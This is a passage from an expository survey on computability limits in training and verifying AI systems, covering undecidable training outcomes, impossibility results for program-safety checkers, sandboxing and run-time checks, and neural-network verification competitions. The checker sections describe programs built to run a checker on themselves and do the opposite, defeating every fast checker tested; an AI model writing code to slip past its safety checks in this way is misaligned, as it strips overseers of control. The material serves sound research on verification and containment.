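A single network trained in discrete steps can also simulate a computer. *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (2020) constructs a loss on which gradient descent steps through the states of a Turing machine with a finite tape. The loss is lower when the machine has halted than at any earlier point, so predicting whether the loss will reach that level means predicting whether the machine halts. The construction depends on a "stop-gradient" operation, which leaves chosen parts of the loss out of the gradient,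 so the updates don't follow the slope of the whole loss.

Learning dynamics can be unpredictable and still guarantee good average performance. Under replicator dynamics, a player's average reward over time T falls short of the best fixed action's by at most a constant divided by T. This holds in every game, including the one that simulates a universal Turing machine, but it doesn't show where the players will end up.

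For equilibria, a more practical obstacle is the difficulty of computing each step. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) describes a process that leads to equilibrium, but computing one step of it is as hard as computing the equilibrium itself. The paper proves that no process with easily computed steps and certain other properties can reach equilibrium in every game, unless some widely held beliefs about computational complexity are false.

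### The lowest loss and the best weights

The limit of training can be uncomputable even when the lowest possible loss is easy to compute. *Computability of Optimizers* (Lee, Boche and Kutyniok, 2023) proved this for algorithms whose inputs are real numbers. The algorithm can read each input to any finite accuracy before it answers.

A one-variable problem shows why this matters. Given a number y, choose x between −1 and 1 to make y·x as large as possible. The best choice is 1 if y is positive and −1 if y is negative, and if y is zero every x is equally good. No algorithm can always return an x within 0.9 of a best choice, because it must answer after reading y to some finite accuracy. If it returns an x of zero or more when y is zero, it returns the same x for some tiny negative y that it can't distinguish from zero at that accuracy. The only best choice for that y is −1, which is at least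 1 away. If it instead returns a negative x when y is zero, it fails in the same way for some tiny positive y.

But the largest possible value is |y|, which is easy to compute. Choosing the wrong x gives a value at most 2|y| below this maximum, and an algorithm can make the gap as small as required by reading y more accurately.

Lee and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind and applied it to investment portfolios, linear programs and a small neural network. The network has three inputs, three hidden units and nine adjustable weights. Given 14 or more training examples, no algorithm can always return weights within a distance of 4 from weights that minimise the loss. So even if a method's weights converge to the best ones for every data set, no computable stopping rule can guarantee that they are within that distance.

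Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns the network's weights, not the function it computes. Swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function, so a network can be far from a particular set of weights and still behave the same way. The researchers expect similar results for larger networks but haven't proved them.

According to *Iterative Optimization of Multidimensional Functions on Turing Machines under Performance Guarantees* (2025), one algorithm can compute the minimum value of every computable continuous function on a given box, but some of these functions reach their minimum only at points that no algorithm can compute. *Computability of the Optimizer for Rate Distortion Functions* (2025), which extends such results to data compression, credits Specker with discovering that such functions exist. A program can still find a point whose value is within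 any chosen margin of the minimum by checking a fine enough grid.

One can also ask whether any weights reach a target error. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023) shows that the decidability of this question depends on the function each unit applies to its input. With exact real weights, the question is decidable for ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and undecidable for units that apply a sine function. For sigmoid units, which use the exponential function, it is equivalent to a problem of Alfred Tarski's that was still open in 2023. If some weights meet the target and would still meet it when slightly altered, a search through all rational weights will eventually find a solution.

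Limiting the weights to rational numbers of bounded length makes the question decidable, because there are only finitely many candidates. The calculation may still be impractical. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, proved that in this setting training deep networks with polynomial units of degree 2 or more is #P-hard, which most computer scientists believe makes it harder than NP-complete problems. Even finding the sign of one partial derivative of the loss is intractable under standard assumptions.

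### Networks that exist but cannot be trained

The results on optimisers leave open whether an algorithm could find a network that computes the right function. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, showed that sometimes no algorithm can. They studied the reconstruction of a signal x from measurements y = Ax, with fewer measurements than unknowns. This problem arises in MRI when the scanner takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels. Many signals fit the measurements, so standard methods choose one by minimising a formula that favours signals with few non-zero entries.

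For every problem in the paper, a network exists that gives the minimising signals for the sample measurements. The training algorithm can read A and y to any accuracy, but never exactly. For any whole number K of at least 3, there is a class of well-conditioned problems for which the following all hold:

- No algorithm can produce a network accurate to K digits for every problem in the class, and no randomised algorithm can do so with a probability above 1/2.
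- An algorithm can achieve K − 1 digits, but there is no limit on how much training data it may need.
- An algorithm can achieve K − 2 digits with a fixed amount of data, which can be as little as one item.

The class of problems depends on K, so the theorem doesn't set one universal limit on accuracy. It applies to every network architecture. According to the preprint *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, it also holds for machines that can solve the halting problem. The obstacle is therefore a lack of exact information about the input, and extra computing power can't supply that information.

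In *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, Colbrook reports an experiment with a 19 × 20 matrix and 8,000 training samples. The target error was 0.001, but the two types of network tested had errors of 0.0030 and 0.0026. Increasing the accuracy of the inputs from 10 binary places to 30 didn't change either figure at the precision reported.

If the entries of A and y are exact rational numbers, an algorithm can compute a minimising signal to any accuracy. A computer always stores rational numbers, so it can solve the stored problem. But the stored matrix is usually a rounded version of the true one, and the stored and true problems can have very different solutions.

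Colbrook and colleagues also found conditions under which an algorithm can build accurate networks. Under these conditions, any signal that nearly minimises the formula is close to the true signal, provided that the true signal is nearly sparse and the noise is small. The error of the networks their algorithm builds falls exponentially with the number of layers, down to a level set by the noise and by how far the signal is from sparse. The conditions typically hold in MRI, so the theorem doesn't rule out accurate networks for MRI.

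### What a fixed stopping point leaves open

Developers can avoid endless training by limiting the number of steps. A run of a million steps always ends with definite weights. A program can then calculate the gradient at those weights, and testers can bound the model's error using fresh cases. None of the theorems in this section prevents this. But the usual signs that training has converged can be misleading.

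A small gradient doesn't show that the weights are near a limit. Suppose the loss is e^(−w) for a single weight w that starts at zero. Under continuous-time gradient descent, w = ln(1 + t) at time t, and the loss is 1/(1 + t). At t = 1,000,000, the loss and the size of the gradient are both about one in a million, but w is about 13.8 and will keep growing without bound.

*SAD Neural Networks* (2025) proves that under continuous gradient descent on networks definable in an o-minimal structure, which include most standard ones, the loss always converges to one of finitely many values. The weights either converge to a point where the gradient is zero or grow without bound. For many polynomial targets, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it, so the weights grow forever. *On the gradient conjecture at infinity* (2026) shows that the direction of such growing weights still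 converges under smoothness conditions on the units and the loss. These theorems assume exact real numbers and continuous time. They rule out endless cycling in this setting, but they don't give a number of steps after which training is nearly finished.

Another common sign is that a model's predictions have stopped changing. Lu tested stopping rules on 600 artificial learning tasks, with a target error of at most 2%. In one experiment, a tenth of the inputs came from the full range of cases and the rest from a narrower set. Stopping when predictions became stable left the error above the target in 193 of the 600 trials. In another experiment, only 1% of inputs came from the full range, and Lu tried a rule that stopped training only after the model passed a test on fresh labelled examples. It did so in 91% of trials, with an average error of 0.3%, and the error never exceeded the target.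 A model that passes such a test can still be wrong about rare inputs. In the same experiment, learners that had to be proven right about every input before stopping reached that point in fewer than 5% of trials.

All these checks describe the model at one step, and further training can change it. An update rule could leave the weights unchanged while it runs some program p in the background, then overwrite them if p halts. The model would pass the same tests at every step before that, and no algorithm could tell, for every p, whether the weights will ever change.

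Ordinary training can undo earlier learning without a hidden program. New data change the loss, so a gradient that was small on the old data may be large on the new. A network that keeps learning can also lose earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, a 2020 paper, treats this as a conflict between learning quickly and keeping what was already learned.

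Freezing the weights removes the problem. If the model must keep learning, developers can test each new version on fresh cases before using it. To keep the total risk of a false conclusion at 5% over an endless series of updates, they can give update j a risk of 5%/(j(j + 1)), since these shares add up to 5%. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% then takes about 3,700 trials without a failure for the first update and about 16,800 for the thousandth. Developers can't test a version until it exists, so these tests can't establish today that all future versions will pass.

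## Can any checker certify every safe program?

Tests on fresh cases can put a limit on how often a program fails, but some rules must never be broken. For example, an AI assistant that writes and runs its own code might have to obey the rule that no program may ever delete the backups. To enforce this in advance, a checker would have to read each program and decide whether it will ever delete them.

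No checker can correctly judge the safety of every program. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* by turning the halting problem into a question about harm. For any input I and any program T that can't perform the forbidden action itself, we can write a second program that runs T on I and then performs the forbidden action. The second program breaks the rule if and only if T halts on I, so a checker that was always right would solve the halting problem.

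Every checker must therefore sometimes be wrong or give no verdict. For example, a checker that refuses every program always gives a verdict, but it is wrong about all the safe ones. A checker that runs each program and refuses it only when the program misbehaves is never wrong, but it never approves anything, so safe programs get no verdict.

A checker that always gives a verdict can have a small error rate only as an average over many programs, not on each program separately. The "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" that Alfonseca and colleagues suggest is the best we can hope for must therefore be such an average. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a checker that flips coins and is right with probability at least 2/3 on every program. A program without coins could then try all coin sequences of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, and return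 the first verdict that more than half the sequences of some length produce. At most a third of the sequences of any length produce the wrong verdict, so this program would always be right, which is impossible. A checker that may withhold its verdict can avoid errors altogether.

### Confirming violations and confirming compliance

Pérez-Acle's checker knows the rule, can read the code, and can take as long as it likes, but it must back each verdict with finite evidence that a machine can check. The analysis covers three rules for a program p:

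- **Safety:** for every number of steps t, p has not performed the forbidden action within t steps.
- **Confidentiality:** Out(p, 0) = Out(p, 1), where Out(p, h) is the complete sequence of values that p publishes when a secret bit is h.
- **Response:** for every input n, there is a number of steps t within which p answers.

A property is confirmable, as halting is, exactly when finite evidence of this type can establish it for every program that has it. Violations of the safety rule are confirmable. For example, if p performs the forbidden action at step 5,000, the step number is the evidence, and anyone can check it by running p for 5,000 steps.

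No checker can confirm compliance for every program that obeys the safety rule. For the confidentiality and response rules, no checker can confirm every case of compliance, and none can confirm every violation. The proofs build a test program from an arbitrary machine M.

| Property | Test program | If M never stops | If M stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys safety | Run M, then perform the forbidden action | Obeys | Violates |
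| Obeys confidentiality | Run M, then publish the secret bit | Obeys, since it publishes nothing | Violates |
| Violates confidentiality | If the bit is 0, publish 0. If it is 1, run M, then publish 0 | Violates, since it publishes only when the bit is 0 | Obeys |
| Obeys response | On input n, run M for n steps. If M has stopped, loop forever. Otherwise answer 0 | Obeys | Violates, since it never answers large inputs |
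| Violates response | Run M, then answer 0 | Violates | Obeys |

In every row, the test program has the property exactly when M never stops. A procedure that could confirm the property for every program that has it could therefore detect every M that runs forever. Running M detects the cases where it stops, so doing both in parallel would solve the halting problem.

The confidentiality rule covers the published values and their order but not their timing, so the result may not apply to an observer who can measure when values are published. The confidentiality and response rules are also harder to check than the safety rule, because a hypothetical device that solved the halting problem would be enough to decide the safety rule but not the other two.

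### Which rules can finite evidence settle?

Pérez-Acle also found exactly which rules about a program's visible behaviour (its forbidden actions, published values and answers) finite evidence can confirm. A finite record lists the first few of these events on finitely many inputs. Compliance with a rule is confirmable if and only if an algorithm can list a set of finite records such that a program complies exactly when its behaviour begins with one of them.

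A finite record of a program's behaviour can confirm the rule "calls the audit log on input 0", because nothing the program does later can undo the call. It can't confirm "never deletes the backups", because the program could delete them after the record ends. It can't confirm "answers every input" either, because it covers only finitely many inputs and the program might not answer the next one.

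The theorem implies that if a rule permits some behaviour and forbids some, one of its two verdicts is not confirmable. The rule must either permit or forbid a program that runs forever without doing anything visible. The only finite evidence for that verdict would be an empty record. But every program's behaviour begins with an empty record, so if this evidence were enough, the rule would have to give the same verdict on all programs, which contradicts the assumption that it permits some behaviour and forbids some.

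Pérez-Acle suggests that people who need certifiable rules should require a program to perform a visible act, such as publishing a signed statement before doing anything else. Such a rule can supplement a ban but not replace it, because evidence that the program published the statement doesn't show what it will do next.

### A time limit makes checking possible but slow

If a rule covers only the first T steps of a run, a checker can always decide whether a program follows it by running the program for T steps. For some programs, no checker can reach the same verdict much sooner by reading the code.

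For any checker D and time limit T, one can write a program d that runs D on d's own code, performs the forbidden action if D approves d, and stops without doing anything if D refuses. If T is a million steps and D reaches its verdict after a thousand, d has plenty of time to act, and D is wrong either way. A checker that is always right must therefore run for a million steps on d, up to a constant factor for the overhead of running one program inside another. The program d is also short, since its length grows only with the number of digits in T.

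In the worst case, an always-correct check of a program's code is not much faster than running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden action. A checker that is much faster on every program must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it hasn't performed the forbidden action within 2^m steps, it never will. But an always-correct checker needs on the order of 2^m steps for some program of about m bits. For m = 64, running 2^m steps at a billion per second would take about 585 years. The checker also needs at least as much memory as the programs it checks, minus a fixed amount.

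### Random programs and hostile ones

These theorems are about the worst case. To find out how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine with three registers, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. The instructions could copy and compare numbers, add or subtract one, jump to another line, publish a value, answer, or perform the forbidden action. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and approved it if it had not performed the forbidden action.

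Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of these misbehaved almost immediately. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test wrongly approved 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9%, and a 32-step test 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs at any program length tested.

Longer tests did not remove errors about confidentiality. At 4,096 steps, the test wrongly refused 5,434 programs that kept the secret. Nearly all of them had already failed at 1,024 steps. These programs published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret bit, but at different speeds, so whenever the test stopped, one sequence was longer than the other. The errors affected at most 0.37% of compliant programs at any test length.

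To judge these errors, Pérez-Acle found the correct verdicts by methods such as running a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. The error counts leave out programs that none of these methods could settle. These may include the hardest cases, so the true error rates could be higher. Random strings of instructions are also unlike the code that people or AI models write.

A second experiment tested eight checkers on programs written to defeat them, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Each program ran the checker on itself, then did the opposite of what the checker predicted. The checker that simulated the program for the whole time limit was right every time. The other seven were wrong at every limit, including one that simulated half the allowed steps and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction. A short test may therefore work well on code whose author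 isn't trying to defeat it, but give little protection against an author who knows how it works.

### A program whose safety is an open problem

Some programs are hard to certify even though they don't refer to their checker. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A readable program of a few lines can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and perform the forbidden action if it reaches an even number that is not such a sum. This program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true.

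Mathematicians have found no counterexample up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture is still open. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) still treated it as unproved on 4 December 2026. If the conjecture were independent of ZFC, it would be true and the program would be safe, because a counterexample would give a finite disproof.

Whether a particular program is safe can remain unknown for a long time and then be settled. Aaronson, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, announced a machine with 5,372 states that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of primes, is false. Suppose a program runs this machine and does something forbidden only after the machine stops. Nobody knew whether such a program was safe until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model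 Claude proved the hypothesis and so showed that it is. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checked code, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

Testing can also mislead. *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, a fact-checking page by plusbeauxjours, gives the example of li(x), a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x. The estimate has never been below the true count in any check up to 10¹⁹, but mathematicians have proved that it falls below the count near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. A program that performs the forbidden action the first time this happens would pass any feasible test but still be unsafe.

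### A safe program that ZFC cannot clear

A program could search for a contradiction in ZFC and perform the forbidden action only if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, this program is safe, but ZFC cannot prove that it is, because ZFC cannot prove that the search will never succeed.

Researchers have written programs of this kind as explicit Turing machines. Such a machine reads and writes 0s and 1s on a tape, and its size is its number of states, each with one instruction for reading a 0 and one for reading a 1. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built one with 7,910 states in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016). bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* explains that searching directly through the theorems of ZFC seemed to need too many states, so their machine instead looks for a counterexample to a statement about graphs by the logician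 Harvey Friedman. The argument for independence relies on a result of Friedman's that has no published proof.

Later machines are much smaller. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists one with 1,919 states, which Stefan O'Rear found the same month, and one with 432, which Andrew Wade found in August 2025. Between 11 and 21 October 2026, four people reduced the record to 335, 254, 230 and then 215 states. They used ChatGPT to help find two of the machines and Claude to help formalise the last three. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the current smallest machine, which has at most 430 instructions and searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice). ZF proves the same facts about programs as ZFC.

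Mathematicians have worked out which machines with up to five states stop, using methods that ZF can formalise. The smallest machine that ZF cannot settle therefore has between 6 and 215 states, if ZF proves no false statements about whole numbers. Aaronson has conjectured that there is a 20-state machine that ZF cannot settle.

Adding the axiom that ZFC is consistent would let a checker approve the contradiction-searching program, but every checker that approves only safe programs still fails to approve some safe ones. Pérez-Acle describes a program q that searches for evidence that would make the checker approve q, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If such evidence existed, q would be unsafe and the checker would approve it. Since the checker approves only safe programs, no such evidence exists, so q is safe but the checker never approves it.

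The program q consists of the checker's code and a wrapper whose length hardly depends on the checker. For four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the wrapper was 938 to 949 characters long. Adding q to the list of approved programs produces a new checker, which misses a different safe program. Every such checker misses infinitely many safe programs, because if it missed only finitely many, adding them to the list by hand would produce a checker that misses none, which is impossible.

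### Rejecting and rewriting

In practice, a checker can refuse every program that it can't prove safe. Let P be the set of programs that obey the rule, and O the set that the checker is obliged to approve. The checker needs a set A with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

so that A contains everything it must approve and nothing it must refuse. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some such A is decidable. If the checker may keep waiting on some programs, A only has to be confirmable. The task is impossible if the checker must approve every safe program, since A would then equal P, which is not confirmable.

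For example, the checker could approve exactly the programs that contain no instruction for the forbidden action. It can decide this by reading the code, and it would approve infinitely many programs. Linux uses a more sophisticated version for eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside the core of the operating system. Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. Another approach, proof-carrying code, requires the author to supply a safety proof with each program, so the checker only has to check the proof.

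A checked proof establishes only the statement as written. Karazoupis showed this by writing a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture for the proof assistant Lean. It used a form of subtraction that never gives a result below zero, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as adding up to every even number from 6 upward. All six proof-checking programs correctly accepted the proof, even though 3 + 3 was the wrong sum for 999,997 of the 999,998 numbers examined.

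If a checker refuses every unproved program, the share of acceptable programs it rejects depends on how crude it is. Pérez-Acle measured this on small finite models, for which an exact answer is always possible. A checker that approved only models with no forbidden action anywhere admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, a checker that approved only models that publish nothing admitted 35.3% of the acceptable models with three states and 10.9% of those with five. More careful methods did better on safety. In another experiment, which covered all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, they settled the safety of 98.2% without error. They settled confidentiality for only 42.6% of the programs whose correct verdict was known.

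Programmers can reduce this problem by writing programs that are easy to check. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Engineers routinely predict some consequences of running a specific piece of code.

If a program is hard to check, the programmer can often change it. For example, the program that runs T and then performs the forbidden action could be limited to a million steps in total. A checker could then run it in a sandbox for that many steps to find out whether it performs the action. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, limits the computation in every transaction in a similar way. The limit also prevents the program from doing useful work that takes longer.

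A run-time check avoids having to predict what T will do. It intercepts the forbidden action whenever the program attempts it, so the safety proof only has to cover the intercepting code. The program might then stop halfway through a legitimate task, and every attempted action has to pass through the check.

Similar changes work for the other rules. A program that returns "no answer found" at a deadline always responds, but its response may be useless. A program with no access to a confidential memo can't reveal its contents, but it can't summarise them either. All these changes also require a precise description of what the program must or must not do. A run-time check can block a command to delete a backup, but it can block "harm" only if someone has specified which actions are harmful.

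## Which trained networks can be verified, and at what cost?

No checker can certify every safe program, but many trained networks are much simpler than arbitrary programs. A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers and stops, so the halting problem doesn't arise. A typical safety property is that the output stays within stated limits for every input in some bounded region. For an image classifier, the property might be that no small change to the pixels of a given photograph changes the label.

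### Networks made of straight pieces

A ReLU unit replaces negative inputs with zero, so its graph has two straight pieces. Once we fix which piece each unit is on, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming can find its largest output exactly. A verifier can therefore decide whether the output ever exceeds a given limit by checking every combination of pieces.

For example, two ReLU units can compute the distance between two numbers x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

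|x₁ − x₂| = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, tracks only the range of each quantity. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs at most 1 and the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but loose, because the two units are never positive at the same time. Splitting the problem into two cases gives the true maximum, which is 1. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the network computes x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1, and the other case is the same with the inputs swapped.

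A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ cases. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, have 300 units each and so up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

Verifiers avoid most of these cases by using better bounds. The CROWN method bounds each unit's output between straight lines. If z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2 and ReLU(−z) is at most (−z + 1)/2. Adding the two lines cancels z and gives a bound of exactly 1 on |x₁ − x₂|, with no splitting. This doesn't work for |x₁ − x₂| + |x₁ + x₂ − 1|, which also has a maximum of 1 on the unit square, because the lines give a bound of 2. The verifier then has to split on both absolute values, which makes four cases.

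*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that an incomplete verifier stops at such bounds and may answer "unknown". A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. It always reaches an answer eventually, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of units.

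Finding an input that violates the property is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm is fast in the worst case. A violation is quick to check once found, but a fast algorithm for finding violations would also solve thousands of other problems that seem to have no fast algorithm. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem is this hard even for simple properties of one-layer networks. It also repairs a gap in an earlier argument that violations are quick to check. The violating input consists of real numbers, which might need very many digits, so it is safer to record which linear piece each unit is on and find the input by linear programming. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends this argument to every piecewise-linear unit.

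The hardness proof turns logical formulas into networks. For the clause "A or B or not C", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more units per variable compute ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which, for a between 0 and 1, is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1. All these outputs can be zero at once exactly when some choice of truth values satisfies the whole formula.

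An annual competition for verifiers uses networks of this kind as a test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four verifiers settled all 100 of that year's formulas, which had up to 100 variables each. NP-completeness concerns how the worst-case time grows as problems get larger, so it doesn't prevent success on problems of this size.

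### Smooth units

Some networks use curved units such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), or tanh. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. He then asked whether this remains true when statements can also use the exponential function. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved that verification is decidable for networks with sigmoid, tanh and related units if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. They described the question as open.

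*Verisig* (2018) shows that verification of sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory about exponentials, is true. For sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, the result doesn't depend on the conjecture and needs only mild assumptions on the weights.

The open question matters only for exact ties. Suppose the output must stay below a limit of 0.9. Over a bounded region, a verifier can calculate the largest output to any accuracy by checking a fine enough grid, because the output can change only so fast between grid points. A sufficiently accurate calculation gives the answer if the maximum is 0.8999 or 0.9001, but no finite accuracy is enough if it is exactly 0.9. A verifier that may err when the maximum is within a small margin of the limit therefore always finishes. Isac and colleagues found that this approximate problem is NP-complete, so in the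 worst case networks with curved units are about as hard to verify this way as networks with straight ones.

### Networks that read inputs of any length

A recurrent network processes its input one item at a time and carries numbers forward from each step to the next. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network with a fixed number of units and rational weights can simulate any Turing machine.

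Such a network can store a stack of bits in a single number. In base 4, the digit 1 can stand for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. The stack 1, 0 is then 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. To put another 1 on top, the network divides by 4 and adds 3/4, which gives 0.953125. It can read the top bit by multiplying by 4, subtracting 2, and limiting the result to the range from 0 to 1.

Because these networks can run any program, no algorithm can determine for every network whether it will ever produce a forbidden output, or for every pair of networks whether they behave identically. For example, if one network outputs 0 until a simulated program stops and then outputs 1, while another always outputs 0, the two behave identically exactly when the program runs forever.

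The simulation needs more digits as the stack grows. If each of 100 units stores 16 bits, the network has at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states, so both questions are decidable, although no computer could examine that many states.

Even with exact numbers and inputs of any length, a property of a particular network can have a short proof. Suppose a unit's state h changes to 0.9h + u at each step, where u is between −0.05 and 0.05. If h starts between −0.5 and 0.5, it stays there forever, because 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.5. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) applies intervals of this kind to small networks that classify documents. For some documents, it proves that the label stays the same however many copies of a given passage come before the document, even if each copy is altered slightly in a different way. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, so they don't strictly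 cover the rounded calculations of a deployed model.

How tight the method's bound is depends on how the state changes. In one of their examples, the state rotates as it shrinks. A disturbance of size ε at each step never moves the state further than 4.7ε from zero, but the interval bound grows to about 200 million ε after 100 steps. Tracking a disk instead of a box keeps the bound at 4.7ε.

### Transformers

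Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process all earlier parts of a text at once instead of carrying a state forward. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers that read a text and then accept or reject it, as a spam filter does. The question is whether an algorithm can tell if a given transformer accepts at least one text. Many safety questions have this form, such as whether a filter ever accepts a message that contains a particular set of warning signs.

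They proved that, for an idealised class of transformers with exact arithmetic, no algorithm can always determine whether a given transformer accepts any text. The proof uses an undecidable problem about whether a matching pattern of tiles exists. A text can list the pattern's rows, each one tile longer than the last, and the transformer can use attention to check that neighbouring tiles match. It therefore accepts some text exactly when a matching pattern exists. The problem is still undecidable if the number of bits in each calculation grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

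Limiting the length of the text makes the problem decidable, since there are only finitely many texts to try. The problem is then NP-complete if the limit is comparable to the size of the problem description. If the limit can be exponentially larger, as when it is written in digits (e.g. 1,000,000), the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, a class whose hardest problems provably take exponential time. Fixing the number of bits used in each calculation also makes the problem decidable, even with no limit on length, but the problem can still be as hard as any in NEXPTIME.

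Chatbots also read the text they have written. Sälzer and colleagues note that earlier researchers had shown that transformers with this ability, again in an idealised form, are as powerful as Turing machines. Real chatbots, by contrast, have a maximum context length and fixed-width numbers.

### Policies in a partly observed world

Uncertainty about the world a policy acts on can make a question undecidable even if the policy is simple. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the world has finitely many states, each action changes the state with known probabilities, and the agent gets only limited information about the current state. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such world, whether some policy, given unlimited time to act, succeeds with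 more than a given probability.

The proof adapts an older result about machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random. That result shows that no algorithm can always tell whether there is a string that such a machine accepts with more than a given probability. The string corresponds to the actions of an agent that sees nothing and must choose them all in advance.

If a good enough policy exists, a program can eventually find one by working through all finite plans and calculating how likely each is to succeed, but if none exists, the search never ends. The second case is the one that matters when "success" means causing a disaster, because a search can refute the claim that no policy can cause the disaster with a probability above 1%, but may never confirm it.

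Checking one given policy is much easier. If the policy has a finite memory and the world is a known finite model, the two together form a system with finitely many states, and the chance of ever reaching a bad state is the solution to a set of linear equations. Suppose that at each step a robot finishes its job with probability 10%, breaks something with probability 0.1%, and otherwise carries on. The chance p that it ever breaks something satisfies

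p = 0.001 + 0.899p,

so p is about 0.99%, with no limit on how long the job takes.

*Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* points out that systems of linear equations can be solved in polynomial time. For many kinds of goal, an algorithm can also construct a policy in polynomial time if the agent always sees the full state and the model lists every state separately. But the list may be too long to write down, since a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states.

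### How large are the verified networks?

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports final results for seven verifiers on 25 sets of problems. In 2026 the competition grew to 13 verifiers and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting, won in both years. In the 2026 main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months using the AI tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

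| Networks | Parameters | Questions that α,β-CROWN settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends less on its number of parameters than on how many units could be on either piece within the region and how loose the bounds become. VGG16 has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but some of its questions allow changes to only a single pixel, and the transformers' attention mechanism is harder to bound. One verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. However, this set is unlikely to expose a false proof, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed it, had removed most cases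 with counterexamples. ACT also lost points on other sets for ten wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

Verifiers can improve greatly on a fixed network. The first attempts to verify ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

Verifiers can still run out of time on larger or wider networks. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make them easier to verify, then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about them. It ran out of time on 5%. For one network, widening the layers raised the share of questions that timed out from 6.6% to 14.3%.

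Memory also limits which networks can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with a single hidden layer whose weights took up 4 GB, and verification needed almost 27 GB. Splitting the work between two graphics processors halved the memory each one needed, but their way of splitting it loosened the bounds, especially in deeper networks. Splitting only the stored weights left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks.

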